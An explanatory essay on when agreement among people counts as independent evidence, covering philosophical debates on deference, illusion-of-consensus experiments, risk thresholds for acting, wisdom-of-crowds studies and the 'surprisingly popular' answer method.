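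Occasional disagreement doesn't prove that people are independent. In another of Barnett's examples, a student called Chad rolls a die before answering a logic question. He copies his classmate Beth unless he rolls a six, in which case he gives the opposite answer. If Beth is right five times in six, Chad is right about 72% of the time. The two sometimes disagree, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six.

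### Do copied opinions count?

Philosophers disagree about whether people who rely on one another's opinions can add evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He considers the old argument that God must exist because nearly everyone believes it. Even if nearly everyone did, he says, their agreement would be weaker evidence the more they had influenced one another or learned from the same sources. He adds that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

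Kelly also discusses an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford almost all accepted a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. Philosophers who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was a coincidence. Kelly accepts that a student may be more reliable if she believes her teacher than if she decides for herself, but says her belief then adds no evidence beyond the teacher's.

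Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that whether a second person's agreement counts as extra evidence depends on how that person relied on the first. Barnett illustrates her objection with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' papers. Beth and Chad have given one answer and Anna the other, but Chad copied Beth. Lackey thinks Chad's answer can still count if he checked Beth's work, or at least considered whether she was reliable.

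Suppose each of the three would be right five times in six when working alone. Suppose also that if Chad checks Beth's answer, he catches half of her mistakes and never changes a right answer.

| How Chad reached the same answer as Beth | Chance that they are right, given that Anna disagrees |
|---|---|
| Copied blindly | 50% |
| Copied and checked | 67% |
| Worked alone | 83% |

A person who has seen someone else's answer can sometimes provide better evidence than one who hasn't, though Pilditch and colleagues report that people tend not to realise this. For example, if Chad checks Beth's answer and rejects it, she is certainly wrong, whereas if he had worked alone and disagreed, the two answers would only have cancelled out.

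Coady's argument that followers can add evidence applies even to people who don't check the answer at all. According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he thinks people can be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters.

Suppose a visitor thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, and a local forecaster predicts rain. The visitor thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or useless, and right half the time. Her forecast therefore raises the visitor's estimate of the chance of rain to 70%. Suppose also that each local who has followed her record would repeat her forecasts 80% of the time if she were good and 20% of the time if she were useless.

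If one local repeats the forecaster's prediction of rain, the visitor should raise the chance of rain to 82%. If a second local who has judged the forecaster's record separately also repeats it, the chance rises to 88%. However many locals repeat the prediction, the chance can never go above 90%, because their repeating it is evidence only that the forecaster is good, and good forecasters are wrong 10% of the time. If five forecasters the visitor knew equally little about all predicted rain independently, the chance would be about 99%.

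The dispute is therefore narrower than it looks. According to Alves and Posselt, Goldman's formal condition is that a follower adds evidence if he is more likely to agree with the leader when she is right than when she is wrong. The locals meet this condition without checking any forecast, because people who choose good forecasters are more likely to repeat forecasts that turn out to be right. Kelly is right that a student adds no evidence if everyone already knows how reliable her teacher is, but people usually don't know this.

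Barnett adds that if someone already knows that Chad assessed Beth and found her reliable, Chad's agreement with her gives no further reason to trust her. His assessment would have been just as good a reason if he had fallen ill and missed the exam.

Coady applies his argument to climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues, he says, their agreement would be strong evidence, because they can judge who in their field is competent. The forecaster example supports this but also shows its limit. The other scientists' trust would make it more likely that those few were reliable, but it couldn't make the conclusion more secure than reliable work by those few could.

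### Do people notice a shared source?

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people distinguish several sources from one source repeated several times. In one experiment, participants read articles predicting that Japan's economy would grow. For some participants, each article cited a different primary source, while for others they all cited the same one. Both groups were equally confident in the prediction. The paper reports that this happened even when participants had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

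Part of this apparent mistake may be reasonable. Four journalists who cite the same economist may each have considered whether he was worth citing, as the locals did with the forecaster. Readers may also doubt that four different economists are independent, since they might all be using the same government figures.

Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes tested the second explanation in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022). They too found that people hardly distinguished the two kinds of agreement when it was unclear whether the original sources were independent. When they made clear that the sources had used separate data, people gave more weight to the agreement of several sources. Connor Desai says in Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* that explaining how the original sources had used their evidence reduced the illusion.

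These results suggest that people understand independence better than they apply it. If participants thought that the four economists had shared their data, they could reasonably treat them much like one economist, but that wouldn't justify giving one economist the weight of four.

People seem to notice shared evidence when it is easy to see. Richardson and colleagues describe an urn experiment in which three people gave the same answer. Participants were more sceptical if the three had all looked at a single ball instead of each drawing their own. Richardson and colleagues also cite research showing that when a suspect's friend testifies about her alibi, people give his testimony weight only if he contradicts the alibi.

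In their experiments, Richardson and colleagues told participants about a team of five choosing between two model aeroplanes. Four members privately preferred the blue design, but the fifth, who preferred the yellow one, voted first and aloud. Some participants also learned that this person was very popular. Participants predicted how the others would vote and what they would privately believe. The results suggest people know that an early vote or a popular speaker can lead group members to say something other than what they think. Participants trusted a public consensus more when they thought it better reflected the members' real beliefs.

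Pilditch and colleagues argue that even an ideal reasoner, using the probability methods now available, couldn't fully evaluate evidence from people who talk to one another across a network. Anyone relying on such people has to make do with rough questions. Asking "How do you know?" is often enough to discover, for example, that five people heard the same thing from one neighbour.

### How sure is sure enough?

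A person can accept what the majority thinks and still act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement distinguishes disagreeing about what to believe from disagreeing about what to do. The best action depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on what is probably true.

Suppose leaving a building needlessly costs 1, in whatever units one likes, and staying in real danger costs 100. If p is the probability of danger, staying costs 100p on average and leaving costs 1 − p. Leaving is better when

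100p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1/101, or about 1%.

Lena, who smelled burning in a corridor, should have thought there was about a 13% chance of fire after seeing three calm people. If she had wrongly treated their reactions as independent, she would have thought it was 0.4%. Because staying in a fire is much worse than leaving needlessly, she should stay at 0.4% but leave at 13%, even though she would agree with the three people that there is probably no fire.

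If staying in a real fire were 10,000 times as bad as leaving needlessly, the threshold would be about 0.01%. Lena should then leave even if she thought the chance of a fire was 0.4%, so her mistake about independence wouldn't matter. If someone is choosing between two similar restaurants and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and they should go to the one that is more likely to be better.

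The threshold also affects how many people one needs to hear from. Richardson and colleagues give lookouts as an example of when it can make sense to defer to the first few people who speak. If running away does little harm and staying could be fatal, one shout is enough, even from a lookout who is often wrong.

A low threshold means many false alarms. Someone who leaves whenever the danger is just over 1% will usually leave about a hundred times for each real fire. That is worthwhile if the harm from each needless exit is really only 1, but it may be higher, since colleagues who have followed her out ten times for nothing may ignore her the eleventh time. Another option, such as opening the door and asking, often risks less harm than either staying or leaving.

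### Recording opinions before discussion

Groups can also make their agreement more informative by having members write down what they think before they hear from anyone else.

Jan Lorenz and colleagues, in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions with numerical answers, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. The students estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the other group members' estimates or their average, and others saw neither. When students saw this information, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but their collective estimate didn't become more accurate. Someone who saw only the final round would have taken their agreement as stronger evidence of accuracy than it was.

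Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found the opposite in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). More than 1,300 people took part online, many of them in networks where they saw the average estimate of the people they were linked to. When everyone had the same number of links, estimates again moved closer together, but the group's average became more accurate. When one person was linked to everyone else, the group tended to move towards that person's estimate, whether or not this brought it closer to the truth.

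Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to people with more accurate estimates tending to change them less. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 100, 140 and 150, an average of 130. If the first person keeps their guess and the others each move halfway towards the average of the other two guesses, the group's average falls to 122.5. But if the person who guessed 150 keeps their guess and the others move, it rises to 135. Discussion therefore helps if the people who are hardest to persuade are usually the best informed.

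The shape of the network doesn't explain why Lorenz and colleagues got a different result, since nobody in their groups had a central position. But they had only twelve groups, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. In these experiments, people's estimates became more alike after they saw one another's, so a group needs a record of what its members thought beforehand if it wants to know how much independent support an answer had.

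Keeping such a record takes only a few minutes, but people may become attached to what they have written. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing down an answer first made students much less likely to follow a wrong group, but it could also make people resist a group that is right. Most people already give their own judgement too much weight. In Molleman and colleagues' experiment, a few participants almost never changed their first estimate. A group can reduce this problem by keeping the first answers anonymous and asking everyone for a second answer after the discussion.

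### Asking for reasons

A group that records only its members' choices can't tell whether they had the same reason or different ones. Asking for reasons can reveal that eight of ten people relied on the same report. It can also show that a reason doesn't apply, for example if the villagers on the frozen lake explain that they have only ever crossed on foot.

Reasons can also help one person who is right persuade many who are wrong. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) gave people arguments against their own answers to reasoning problems. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while hardly any who had been right switched to a wrong one. Once people saw the argument, they could check the answer themselves, which they can't do with most predictions or medical decisions.

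Giving reasons takes longer than voting, and it favours people who argue well. It can also lead a group to discard knowledge that its members can't put into words. A Tukanoan woman who can't explain why she waits two days before baking cassava might lose an argument to someone with a quicker recipe. Groups should be slower to dismiss an unexplained practice when the people who follow it have long experience and would have noticed if it failed.

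### Looking for the surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes most people are wrong, but a minority knows the right answer and the mistake that others are likely to make. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find that minority's answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will agree with it. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

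One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Suppose 65 out of 100 people say yes, and those 65 expect, on average, that 80% of people will say yes. The other 35 know the right answer but expect 70% of people to say yes.

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share |
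|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.5% | 65% |
| No | 23.5% | 35% |

"No" loses the vote but is surprisingly popular, so the method gives the right answer. Prelec and colleagues tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and doctors' judgements of skin lesions. Overall, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

The method works because the people who know the right answer expect to be outnumbered. If the 35 who know about Harrisburg assumed that most others knew too, and expected only 30% to say yes, the average prediction for "yes" would be 62.5%. "Yes" would then be surprisingly popular, and the method would give the wrong answer.

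An answer can also be surprisingly popular simply because people keep it to themselves. If 10% of people privately think that NASA faked the Moon landings, but the average prediction is that 5% do, the method favours the conspiracy theory.

The method requires everyone to answer a second question and is easy to manipulate. If the 65 people in the Philadelphia example all said they expected nobody to answer yes, the average prediction for "yes" would fall to 24.5%, and their wrong answer would win easily. A group that uses the method therefore has to reward accurate predictions or trust its members to predict honestly.
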